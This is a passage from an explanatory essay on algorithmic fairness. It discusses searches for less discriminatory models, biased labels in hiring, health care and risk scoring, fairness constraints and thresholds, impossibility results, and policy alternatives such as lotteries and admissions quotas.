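Here u is the smallest gap in selection rates so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the chance of error the firm will accept. The value p is an upper bound on the probability that the next model has a smaller gap than the best one so far. Multiplying p by u allows for the most favourable case, in which the next improvement removes the gap completely. The bound holds however the models' disparities are distributed, and the firm can check it after every model without weakening the guarantee. If the firm can measure disparity only on a finite sample, the guarantee also requires an assumption, roughly that sampling error understates the gap for later record-breaking models at least as much as for earlier ones.

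The limit is conservative. If the best gap so far is 10 points and δ is 5%, the limit on the gain from the next model is 0.74 points after 100 models and about 0.1 points after 1,000. In Hays and colleagues' tests on three public datasets, the gains ran out much sooner. After about 60 models, training another gained only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests fewer than ten models were enough. Following their rule generally meant training tens of models too many, and the excess was larger on mortgage data.

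Training was also cheap. Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models and estimated that renting the computers would cost around $165. They used small samples and simple models, so a bank would pay more, but a firm with similar models could hardly argue that training costs too much.

A firm that satisfies the rule has shown only that repeating the same training procedure is unlikely to help. If the procedure produces nearly identical models, the firm will satisfy the rule quickly without exploring much. Hays and colleagues accept this and suggest that the firm then try other changes, such as using different variables. It is also unclear how much cost a firm must bear under the law. In 2020 HUD wrote that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not by itself rule one out.

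### What an outsider can prove

Until a court or legislature creates a duty to search, American plaintiffs have to find the alternative themselves. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 enforcement actions and lists this task first among five problems that researchers could help with.

Good results on past data would not be enough to show that a model with less disparity is a usable alternative. Laufer and colleagues showed this with an absurd rule that accepts only people with a positive label in the firm's development records, but accepts everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records, which are the only ones with labels, and has no disparity among the new applicants because it accepts them all. No employer could use it. But flexible models can also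 memorise their training data, so there is no sharp line between this rule and a real model that fits past data too closely.

A developer would use held-out data to check whether an alternative model's results hold up on new cases. By the time of a trial there may be no such data, because both sides have seen the records. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform in future, and should apply a standard of reasonableness. A simple alternative deserves more trust than a complicated one that happens to fit the existing data. They also proved that finding a less disparate model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. They doubt that this matters much in practice. In some of their own tests, randomly generated models reduced disparity on new data, sometimes without reducing performance.

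Most plaintiffs could not run even that search, since they lack the firm's data and computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for plaintiffs to show that a better model exists without having to build it. The method uses a curve of the best predictive performance possible at each level of disparity. If the firm's model is far from the curve, the firm could have reduced the disparity without predicting any worse.

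To estimate the curve, the plaintiff trains small models with different penalties for disparity and records how each performs. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for the shape of the curve with seven unknown constants, so in principle seven small models are enough to fit it. The plaintiff then uses the fitted formula to extrapolate to a model as large as the firm's. The plaintiff also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the firm's model and of its training set. A judge might well order a firm to disclose this information, even if the model is a trade secret.

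The evidence for the method is still thin. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 invented records with 20 inputs each. They used 100 penalties and trained a model three times for each, far more than the minimum of seven. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The formula fitted the results well but imperfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. A defendant's expert would surely ask which set the plaintiff had used to extrapolate, and why. The researchers don't claim to know whether courts would accept such proof, but they suggest it could at least support a request for more of the firm's data.

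Selective labels are a problem for both sides. An alternative model reduces disparity mainly by accepting people whom the firm's model rejected, so the data is weakest where the two models disagree. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) developed a test that accounts for every possible set of missing outcomes. Sometimes the recorded data alone proves that a model is not the best available, and they can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no worse on disparity, whatever the missing outcomes are.

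When the recorded data does not settle the matter, Liu and colleagues assume that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, those the firm rejected would have turned out like those it accepted. This is plausible if the firm decided mechanically from those facts, but less so if a loan officer also met the applicants and noticed things that were not recorded. The work is theoretical so far, with software and applications to real data still in preparation.

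### What less disparity has cost in tests

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported in 2021 that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was negligible in machine learning for public policy. Hays and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that firms can sometimes reduce disparity without losing accuracy, and their own results mostly support this. Among the models they trained, the highest and lowest disparities were often about 20% apart, while the best and worst accuracies were nearly always within 5% of each other. In the worst case, which was a random forest model applied to mortgage data, choosing the least disparity might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

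These figures probably overstate what a large lender would gain. Hays and colleagues trained their models on samples of 3,000 people, and models vary less when trained on more data. They also drew 45 different samples from each dataset, whereas a firm has only one. The gap between the worst and best models is also larger than what a firm would gain by starting from an average model.

The labels were whether a person earned over $50,000, whether someone in Alabama had a job, and whether a New York mortgage application led to a loan. Each comparison was between white people and everyone else. None of the labels measured loan repayment or job performance.

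Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, studied a much larger reduction in disparity. They trained models to reproduce the ratings of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They then adjusted the models until Black people and everyone else received low-risk ratings at nearly the same rate. Agreement with COMPAS's ratings fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. That is a large loss of agreement, but it is only weak evidence that the models became worse at predicting crime.

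They also compared the models' predictions with records of who was arrested again within two years. In a separate test they aimed for equal error rates (equalised odds) instead of equal ratings. Their counts for 1,244 people give the following results, where the impact ratio compares rates of low-risk ratings:

| | Before equalising ratings | After | Before equalising error rates | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
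| Accuracy against re-arrest | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Re-arrested but rated low risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Not re-arrested but rated high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |

Equalising the ratings reduced accuracy by over 8 points. The adjusted model nearly equalised them by rating about 98% of people as low risk, and it was barely more accurate than rating everyone low risk, which would have been right 64.5% of the time. Equalising the error rates reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points and raised the impact ratio above 0.8. This second result is good evidence for model multiplicity, although the mistakes changed a lot. The model with equalised error rates wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk, but it rated as low risk 110 more people who were later arrested. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention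 against crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that even the larger loss is mostly an illusion, because arrests are a biased record of crime. They cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. The bias is real, but it does not show that the adjusted models predict crime better. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai equalised the ratings, 190 more people who were later arrested got low-risk ratings, and 87 fewer people who were not arrested got high-risk ones. For the adjusted models to predict actual reoffending as accurately as the originals, at least 52 of those 190 would have to have been arrested without reoffending. And if police overlook white drug users, the main error is that the records make white people look too safe, which a model that rates almost everyone as low risk does not correct.

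Their better argument is that courts should care about violent crime, whereas many arrests are for minor offences. But that is a reason to predict something other than arrests, and perhaps to detain fewer people of every race.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of American mortgage applications from 2019. An adjusted model cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants also rose slightly. The rate of false positives rose by 362%, but the label was whether a lender had approved the application, so a false positive was someone a lender had turned down, not someone who defaulted. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate what the extra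 approvals would have cost.

These tests suggest that firms can often moderately reduce disparity while losing very little measured accuracy, and that closing a large gap completely usually means losing more.

### When the label itself is biased

The accuracy floor in a search applies to accuracy as measured against the labels. If those labels are biased, the floor keeps the firm from choosing a model that departs far from the bias. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by taking the data and the target as given, though they noted that a plaintiff could challenge both.

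In the first version of the A and B example, where the ratings were biased against B, an employer that sets its accuracy floor at 99% can use only a model whose decisions differ from the ratings for at most 20 of the 2,000 applicants. That model can accept at most 20 more people from B than one that matches the ratings exactly, which would raise the impact ratio only from 0.70 to 0.74. The employer would discard the model that tracks true quality, because its measured accuracy is far below the floor.

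A lower floor leaves more room but brings another problem. With a floor of 95%, the employer could accept 100 more people from B. They might all be good applicants whom the raters had marked down, or they might all be people who could not do the job:

| | Copies the ratings | Adds 100 good applicants from B | Adds 100 unsuitable applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% |
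| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True accuracy | 92.5% | 97.5% | 87.5% |

The two alternatives look identical in the employer's records, although one is much better than the model it would replace and the other is much worse.

Defenders of the search can answer that real models do not pick people at random. A good applicant with an unfair rating will often have the same qualifications as good applicants with fair ones. A model that reduces disparity by relying less on proxies for group membership will tend to find these unfairly rated applicants. That is plausible, but a search that compares models only on accuracy and impact ratios cannot show whether a model has done this or has just lowered the bar for B. The firm could also try a different target, such as sales. But then agreement with the old ratings would no longer be a sensible floor, and the firm would need other evidence of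 quality.

The more persuasive reply is that nobody has to prove the labels wrong. Plaintiffs who propose a model that tracks true quality have to explain why it matches the employer's ratings less well. If they instead offer one that matches the ratings equally well with less disparity, the employer can't object that it is less valid by the employer's own measure. The floor also limits the damage if the ratings were right. At 99%, the employer would hire at most 20 people who could not do the job.

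How much a search can reduce disparity depends on how many mistakes the original model makes. A model that matches 80% of the labels can have many equally accurate alternatives, but there are hardly any for a model that reproduces biased ratings almost perfectly, even though that model may need correcting most.

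## The case for correcting labels, thresholds and scores

Some researchers think a firm with biased ratings should correct the labels, or adjust for their bias when it trains or uses the model, even if the corrected model then matches the old records less often. The best evidence for this view comes from American health care, where researchers had a second record of the quality that mattered. Employers and lenders usually lack such a record.

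### Choosing a better label

American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems rely on commercial models to find candidates. By industry estimates, such models score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a widely used model at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and included risk scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score above the 97th percentile for the program.

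The model did not use race. Its label was the cost of a patient's care over the year, and it predicted that cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who compared the model's predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

But at the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease were more severe. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The score therefore predicted cost accurately but understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Because everyone in the study had insurance, Obermeyer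 and colleagues considered other explanations for the lower spending, such as difficulty getting to a clinic, lower trust in the health system and doctors' attitudes.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost and another predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They compared the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

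| | Predicts cost | Predicts chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the top 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% | 16.5% | 12.1% |

The second model was about a quarter worse at predicting cost, the old label, but the models performed similarly on the other outcomes. A hospital that insisted on keeping its accuracy at predicting cost would have rejected the second model, even though the program existed to help sick people.

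Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%). *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a measure called AEquity for catching a bad label before anyone builds a model on it. AEquity compares how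 learnable the data is for each group. Among high-risk patients, it differed sharply between Black and white patients when the label was cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. Such a difference is a useful warning sign, but a label can be wrong about both groups without producing one.

The better label may not be perfect either. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a chronic condition, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the white ones despite being sicker, so their records may still understate their illness. The hospital also had an easier problem than most employers because it kept records on patients whether or not they joined the program, and so avoided selective labels. An employer that distrusts its ratings could switch to sales figures, but if managers give their favourites the best territories, those figures may have the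 same bias.

A firm that cannot replace a bad label can still choose its inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding an input can make a model worse when the label is biased, although developers usually assume that more inputs help. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police, and so may be less likely to commit another. In that case, a model that uses neighbourhood will predict arrests better but crimes worse.

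Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose leaving out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, higher values of it predict a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. They also propose leaving it out if it has no relation to the true outcome. They proved this rule for models that are linear in the input. To test it on a partly synthetic public version of the hospital data, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic facts. Whatever the number of places in the program, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

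### Correcting the training

Sometimes a firm can train the right model on biased labels without replacing them. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) showed that a constraint meant to make a model fairer can also make it more accurate. The constraint, called equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, which means the model must accept the same share of people with positive labels in each group.

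In the earlier example of groups A and B, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would do the job well, and the raters mark down 30% of the good applicants in B at random. This time, the model's inputs are informative but far from perfect. The best possible model accepts 500 people from each group, of whom 350 are good, and classifies 70% of all applicants correctly.

In A, those 350 good applicants all have positive labels, so a model that learns from the labels will accept the right 500 people. In B, the raters have marked down 105 of the 350, which leaves 245 positive labels among 500 people, or 49%. A model trained to match as many labels as possible will therefore reject all 500. The rest of B has an even smaller share of positive labels, so the model rejects the whole group.

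| | Trained only to match the labels | Trained with equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from A | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted from B | 0 | 500 |
| Measured accuracy | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 70% |

The raters missed 30% of the good applicants in B, and the model trained on their ratings misses all of them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report a similar effect in real data. They separated the racial bias in the COMPAS records from the bias that the models added, and found that common regression models made the racial bias worse.

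The constraint works because the raters' mistakes are spread evenly. They mark down 30% of the good applicants whom the best model would accept and 30% of those it would reject. The best model therefore still accepts 70% of the people in B with positive labels, the same as in A, and satisfies the constraint. The model that rejects everyone in B could satisfy it only by rejecting everyone in A as well, which would add 200 mistakes in A to avoid 10 in B.

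Blum and Stangl worked out when this succeeds. If mislabeling is the only fault in the data, the constraint recovers the best model whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is B's share of all applicants, ν is the share of B's good applicants whom the raters mark down, and η is how often the best model is wrong. In the example r is 0.5 and ν is 0.3, so the constraint works as long as the best model is wrong less than about 41% of the time. The condition is easier to meet when B is smaller, because the firm then has more sound data from A to keep the model accurate. If B is no more than a quarter of the applicants and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, the constraint works unless the raters mark down every good applicant from B.

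But the guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The two groups must have the same true base rate, and the best model must be equally accurate for both. The raters must make their mistakes at random among the good applicants in B, so the guarantee fails if they are harder on graduates of one college, for example. The model must be able to treat the groups differently, either by using group membership or by inferring it from other inputs. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

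Equal base rates are the assumption most open to dispute. If all the ratings in the example were correct, B would have only 350 good applicants, and the constrained model would accept 245 people from B who can do the job and 255 who cannot. It would be right 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% without the constraint. This loss is small next to the ten points the constraint gains if the ratings are biased, but only because close to half (49%) of the people accepted from B can do the job. With negative labels on half of B's good applicants instead of 30%, the constraint would still gain ten points if the labels were biased, but it would lose seven and a half if they were correct.

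The firm can get the same result in this example by reweighting, which means counting each positive label in B as more than one during training. The weight that makes B's labels as favourable as A's is

(A's positives ÷ A's negatives) ÷ (B's positives ÷ B's negatives)

or (500 ÷ 500) ÷ (350 ÷ 650), which is about 1.86. The 245 positive labels among B's strongest 500 applicants then count as 455, against 255 negative ones, and the model accepts those applicants. In the other half of B the positives count as only 195 against 395, so the model still rejects them.

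Reweighting is simpler than a constraint, but it can miss bias when two faults in the data offset each other. Suppose that 300 of 1,200 applicants in B are good, that the raters label half of those 300 unsuitable, and that two thirds of the unsuitable applicants are missing from the records. The records then contain 600 people from B, of whom 150, or 25%, have positive labels, which matches the true share. If A's share is also 25%, the firm will see no reason to reweight, even though the raters mislabeled half of B's good applicants. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal true positive rates can still recover the best model from data with both faults.

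Other constraints are less reliable. Equalised odds would rule out the best model in the main example, because that model accepts 39% of the people in B with negative labels and 30% of those in A. Equal selection rates would work in that example, but they fail when good applicants from B are missing from the records.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the method works if and only if the data meets Blum and Stangl's conditions. They also extended the result to cases where the best model is more often wrong about some applicants than others, and to any kind of data and model, provided that the best model already has equal true positive rates and is robust. The method therefore still depends on an assumption about the two groups' true, unrecorded qualities.

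### Group thresholds and protected traits as inputs

A firm can also leave the training alone and correct the scores afterwards. If the raters mark down a share ν of B's good applicants at random, then for anyone in B

chance of a positive label = (1 − ν) × chance of being good

If ν is 0.3, the firm can divide B's scores by 0.7. If it accepts everyone above a 50% threshold, it can instead lower the threshold for B to 35%. Sharma and Deshpande found that several common models of data bias change scores by a formula of this general type, which preserves the ranking within each group. A separate threshold for each group is then enough to correct for the bias.

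The correction matters most when places are scarce. In the first section's example, an employer with 500 places took nobody from group B, because good applicants scored 70% in B and 100% in A. After the correction, good applicants in both groups have the same score.

An institution that fully trusts its predictions might also set different thresholds for different groups, because it wants to admit more people from one of them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that making predictions and setting thresholds should stay separate. In their view, a university that wants a more diverse class should still predict as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and can then choose different thresholds to reflect its preference for diversity.

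They tested this on a national survey that followed American pupils from eighth grade in 1988 into their twenties. They used the records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. From school grades and test scores, they predicted which students would finish with a college grade average below 2.75. They then simulated admissions by ranking each racial group separately and admitting from the top of each list.

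If the university allowed 14% of the admitted class to have a GPA below 2.75, it could admit a class that was 7% Black using predictions that ignored race. With the same limit on low grades, the figure rose to 11% when it first adjusted the inputs so that both groups had the same averages, and to 19% when the model used race as an input.

The same school record predicted different college results for Black and white students. A model that ignores race has to apply one formula to everyone, and because most of the students were white, the formula mainly fitted them. It therefore ranked some Black students among the most likely to struggle when they were among the least likely. Removing race from the model harmed some of the students this was presumably meant to protect.

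The result rests on only 469 Black students in one cohort, all of whom had already got into college. All three simulations used race to choose which students to admit, so the comparison shows what race adds to the predictions, but not what would happen if a university ignored race entirely. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan made the general argument again in 2020 and concluded that regulators should require firms to disclose their algorithms but should not otherwise restrict how firms train them.

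*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) argues that regulators and plaintiffs usually compare approval rates and loan terms, and rarely check whether a lender's model identifies creditworthy applicants equally well in each group. A lender could equalise its approval rates and still approve the wrong applicants from the group for which its model is least accurate.

The advice to include race is compatible with the advice from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues to leave some inputs out, because the two address different faults. Kleinberg and colleagues treated college grades as the right thing to predict, and found that the inputs meant different things for different groups. But if the label is biased against a group, a model given group membership can learn the bias more precisely, as in the example of 500 places. An employer therefore has to decide whether it trusts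 its labels before it can know whether using a protected trait would help, and using one may be illegal anyway.

### What no correction can do

Some kinds of equality are incompatible even when labels are perfect. The argument began in 2016, when ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Researchers soon showed why both claims could be true.

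The company was describing precision, which in hiring is the share of accepted applicants who turn out to be good. ProPublica was describing the false positive rate. In hiring, that is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model accepts. The miss rate is the share of good applicants whom it rejects. For any group with a base rate p, these are linked by

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

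The formula follows from counting people. Suppose that a model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups, and that the base rates really are 50% in A and 35% in B, with 1,000 applicants in each:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants | 500 | 350 |
| Good applicants accepted | 350 | 245 |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 87.5 | 61.25 |
| Unsuitable applicants in total | 500 | 650 |
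| False positive rate | 17.5% | 9.4% |

An unsuitable applicant in A is almost twice as likely to be hired as one in B. The employer could raise B's rate to 17.5% by accepting more unsuitable applicants from B, but precision in B would fall to about 68%. No threshold, weight or constraint can avoid this trade-off unless the groups have equal base rates, the model makes no mistakes, or the model is useless, such as one that accepts nobody.

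Alexandra Chouldechova proved the result for decisions of this kind. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a version for scores. They showed that three conditions generally can't all hold: a score means the same thing in each group, the average score among people who turn out well is the same in each group, and so is the average among people who turn out badly. Caro and colleagues point out that these three conditions are usually incompatible with equal outcomes as well.

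The result applies to whatever base rates the calculation uses. If the gap between 50% and 35% exists only in biased ratings, an audit that relies on those ratings will find a conflict between precision and error rates that does not exist for true quality. Better labels would remove this conflict. If the gap is real, better labels will only measure it more exactly, and the employer will still have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

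### How large is the bias?

The main objection to all these corrections is that they require knowing how large the label bias is. Blum and Stangl can calculate ν from the labels only because they assume equal base rates, which treats the whole gap between A and B as error. If half of the gap were real, B would have 425 good applicants, the raters would have marked down 75 of them, and the right threshold for B would be about 41% instead of 35%. If the whole gap were real, the right threshold would be 50%. The employer's records would be the same in all three cases, so critics can fairly say that a developer who picks 35% has assumed the conclusion.

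The best reply is that a developer who leaves the labels alone has also assumed a figure, zero, which is not obviously the most likely value for supervisors' ratings. The developer can find out how much the decision depends on the assumption by repeating the analysis under a range of plausible assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend. In some cases that is enough to decide. In the first training example, 49% of B's strongest 500 applicants had positive labels. If the raters mark down just over 2% of good applicants in B, more than half of the 500 are good, so an employer with even slight doubts about its raters should accept them. If only 35% had positive labels, the raters would have to mark down more than 30% of good applicants for accepting the group to make sense, and the employer would want much stronger evidence.

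The employer can also collect that evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to check one. Suppose an employer gives a careful work trial to 100 randomly chosen people from B with negative ratings. About 23 of them should do well if the raters marked down 150 of the 500 good applicants, and hardly any should if the raters were right. A sample of 100 is easily large enough to distinguish these cases, provided that the people judging the trial do not share the raters' prejudice. The employer should run the same trial in A, since raters who miss good people in both groups are careless but not necessarily biased.

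A trial like this costs far less than hiring everyone the model rejects. A lender could do something similar by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down, though it would lose money on some of them. Defaults take time to observe, and even after the lender learns who repaid, it won't know whether past discrimination made repayment harder. It can use the sample to correct its predictions, but it must still decide how much of a real difference in risk it ought to hold against the applicants.

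## The case for a policy decision instead of a model fix

A lender that knew every applicant's risk exactly would still have to decide whether to lend to people whose risk is high partly because of past discrimination. Some critics would leave this decision to democratic politics. They think that firms should not make it alone, and that researchers cannot make it for them by designing a better model. Legislators can also do things that developers cannot, such as paying for risky loans out of taxes.

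### Fairness as a category error

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that only the whole organisation around a model can be fair or unfair. What happens to people depends on that larger system, including who applies, what the staff do with the scores and whether anyone can appeal. Researchers tend instead to treat fairness as a statistical property of the model, such as equal error rates.

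Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors, people would still disagree about whether courts should jail defendants for crimes they might commit later. Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a tool that scored people at random could also pass one. He knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

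Narayanan's main example is how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. The company said it had considered only cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan calls the result unjust, because the costs probably reflected a long history of segregation. But he sees no technical way to settle how much of that history Amazon should have to remedy, or who should decide. Researchers can supply a fairness definition to support almost any answer, and the public will resist an answer it has not accepted.

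He also doubts that officials could write down their values for developers to encode. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators learn how much they value one goal relative to another only by choosing between actual policies. If so, a firm may struggle even to follow the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues, which requires the firm to say in advance what a one-point reduction in disparity is worth.

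How well the argument applies depends on the label. The hospital that used cost to predict medical need did not have to settle any question of historical justice before changing its label, because its program already existed to help sick people. Narayanan accepts that some problems are like this. Loan default is different, because even perfect repayment records would not establish who should pay for the effects of redlining.

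Narayanan also complains that advocates present redistribution as mere enforcement of existing law. The complaint is only partly fair, because Congress debated disparate impact at length before it passed the 1991 act, and a plaintiff who relies on the act is not avoiding politics. But Congress did not say how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a disparity, so somebody still has to decide that.

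### Changing what surrounds the decision

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) starts from the proof that precision and error rates generally cannot both be equal across groups. Green argues that this conflict seems unsolvable only if the decision is studied in isolation. The conflict arises because the groups differ, and it does so much damage because an unfavorable decision harms the person who receives it. Governments can try to reduce either the differences or the harm.

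In admissions, policymakers could fund schools more equally, so that fewer Black students reach 18 with weaker records. They could also create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, so that a rejection does less harm. Green's evidence that lowering the stakes can work comes from criminal justice. Several American jurisdictions stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase.

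Improving schools would take many years to change who applies to university, and meanwhile the admissions office has to choose next year's class. Green would allow the usual fairness methods where neither harmful consequences nor social hierarchy is a concern, but he expects such cases to be rare among high-stakes decisions. His approach is therefore more useful to a government than to a university or a bank.

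### The critique of predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) questions whether institutions should make such decisions by prediction at all. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about them on that prediction. A model that admits students by their predicted college grades fits this definition, but the St George's program would not, because it imitated past decisions.

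From 387 articles, reports and web pages they picked eight important systems, including HireVue's hiring tools and the lender Upstart's credit model, and checked each for seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A lender that charges risky borrowers more may make them likelier to default.
- The label may not measure what the institution cares about.
- The training data may come from different people than the applicants.
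- Social outcomes may be too hard to predict.
- Errors may fall unequally on different groups in ways no adjustment can fix.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions may use up the savings from automation.
- People may learn to game the system. This was one reason for rejecting a proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after transplant, since patients whose kidneys failed early would have had a better chance of getting one.

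Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, which would reverse the usual burden of proof.

The evidence is thinner for hiring and credit than that summary suggests. Wang and colleagues had concrete evidence of three flaws at HireVue and one at Upstart, and the rest of their evidence was partial or circumstantial. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but secrecy is not evidence of a flaw. The figures they cite imply that, given one worker who succeeded and one who did not, HireVue's models would rank the pair correctly 68–81% of the time, which is far from perfect but could still be better than an interviewer. They accept that private firms deserve more latitude than governments, especially where people can apply elsewhere.

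### Six policies and their costs

A legislature can forbid firms from using even an accurate predictor, as the EU did with sex in insurance pricing. Hawaii bars car insurers from basing rates on a driver's credit rating. If credit scores do predict claims, a ban shifts the cost of those claims from people with low scores to people with high ones. Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, said that insurers charged good drivers with low scores nearly 80% more, according to The Daily Herald's *Washington judge overturns insurance rate credit scoring ban*. When he temporarily banned the scores in 2021, rates rose for hundreds of thousands of customers, according to IA Magazine's *Washington State Judge Overturns Credit Scoring Ban*. The magazine serves insurance agents, whose state association had sued to stop the ban.

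Banning employers from asking for information can widen racial gaps in hiring callbacks. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such bans took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Without the question, employers apparently used race to guess who had a record.

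Governments can also provide more of whatever people are competing for. In 1970 the City University of New York began offering a place to every graduate of the city's high schools. The entering class grew by about three quarters, to 35,000, and many more Black and Puerto Rican students enrolled. The university had to pay for a lot of remedial teaching, and it gave up free tuition during the city's fiscal crisis in 1976. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare program does more good by spending on extra places than on a more accurate model. An employer with only one vacancy does not have that option.

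Public money can cover the extra risk of lending. The Federal Housing Administration, which practised redlining in its early decades, insures mortgages with down payments as low as 3.5%. This helps families with little savings buy homes. Other borrowers normally cover the losses through their premiums, but in 2013 the agency needed about $1.7 billion from the Treasury. Private lenders can also run special purpose credit programs within the new federal limits.

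A university system can admit a fixed share of students from every school. In 1997, after a federal court had stopped the University of Texas from considering race, the state guaranteed students in the top 10% of each high school a place at any public university. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2013), the entering class at Austin was 4.1% Black and 14.5% Hispanic in 1996, when the university still considered race. In the last year before the university resumed considering race, the class was 4.5% Black and 16.9% Hispanic. Some of the rise presumably reflected growth in the state's Hispanic population. Automatic admissions came to fill so much of the class that in 2009 the legislature let Austin cap them at 75%. Students just below the cutoff at competitive schools lost places, and the plan diversifies a university only because the high schools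 are segregated.

Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard. In the earlier example, an employer who fills 500 places from the top takes nobody from group B. A lottery among all 1,000 applicants who score above 50% would instead take about 250 from each group, all of them able to do the job. It would not help anyone whom biased ratings had pushed below the minimum.

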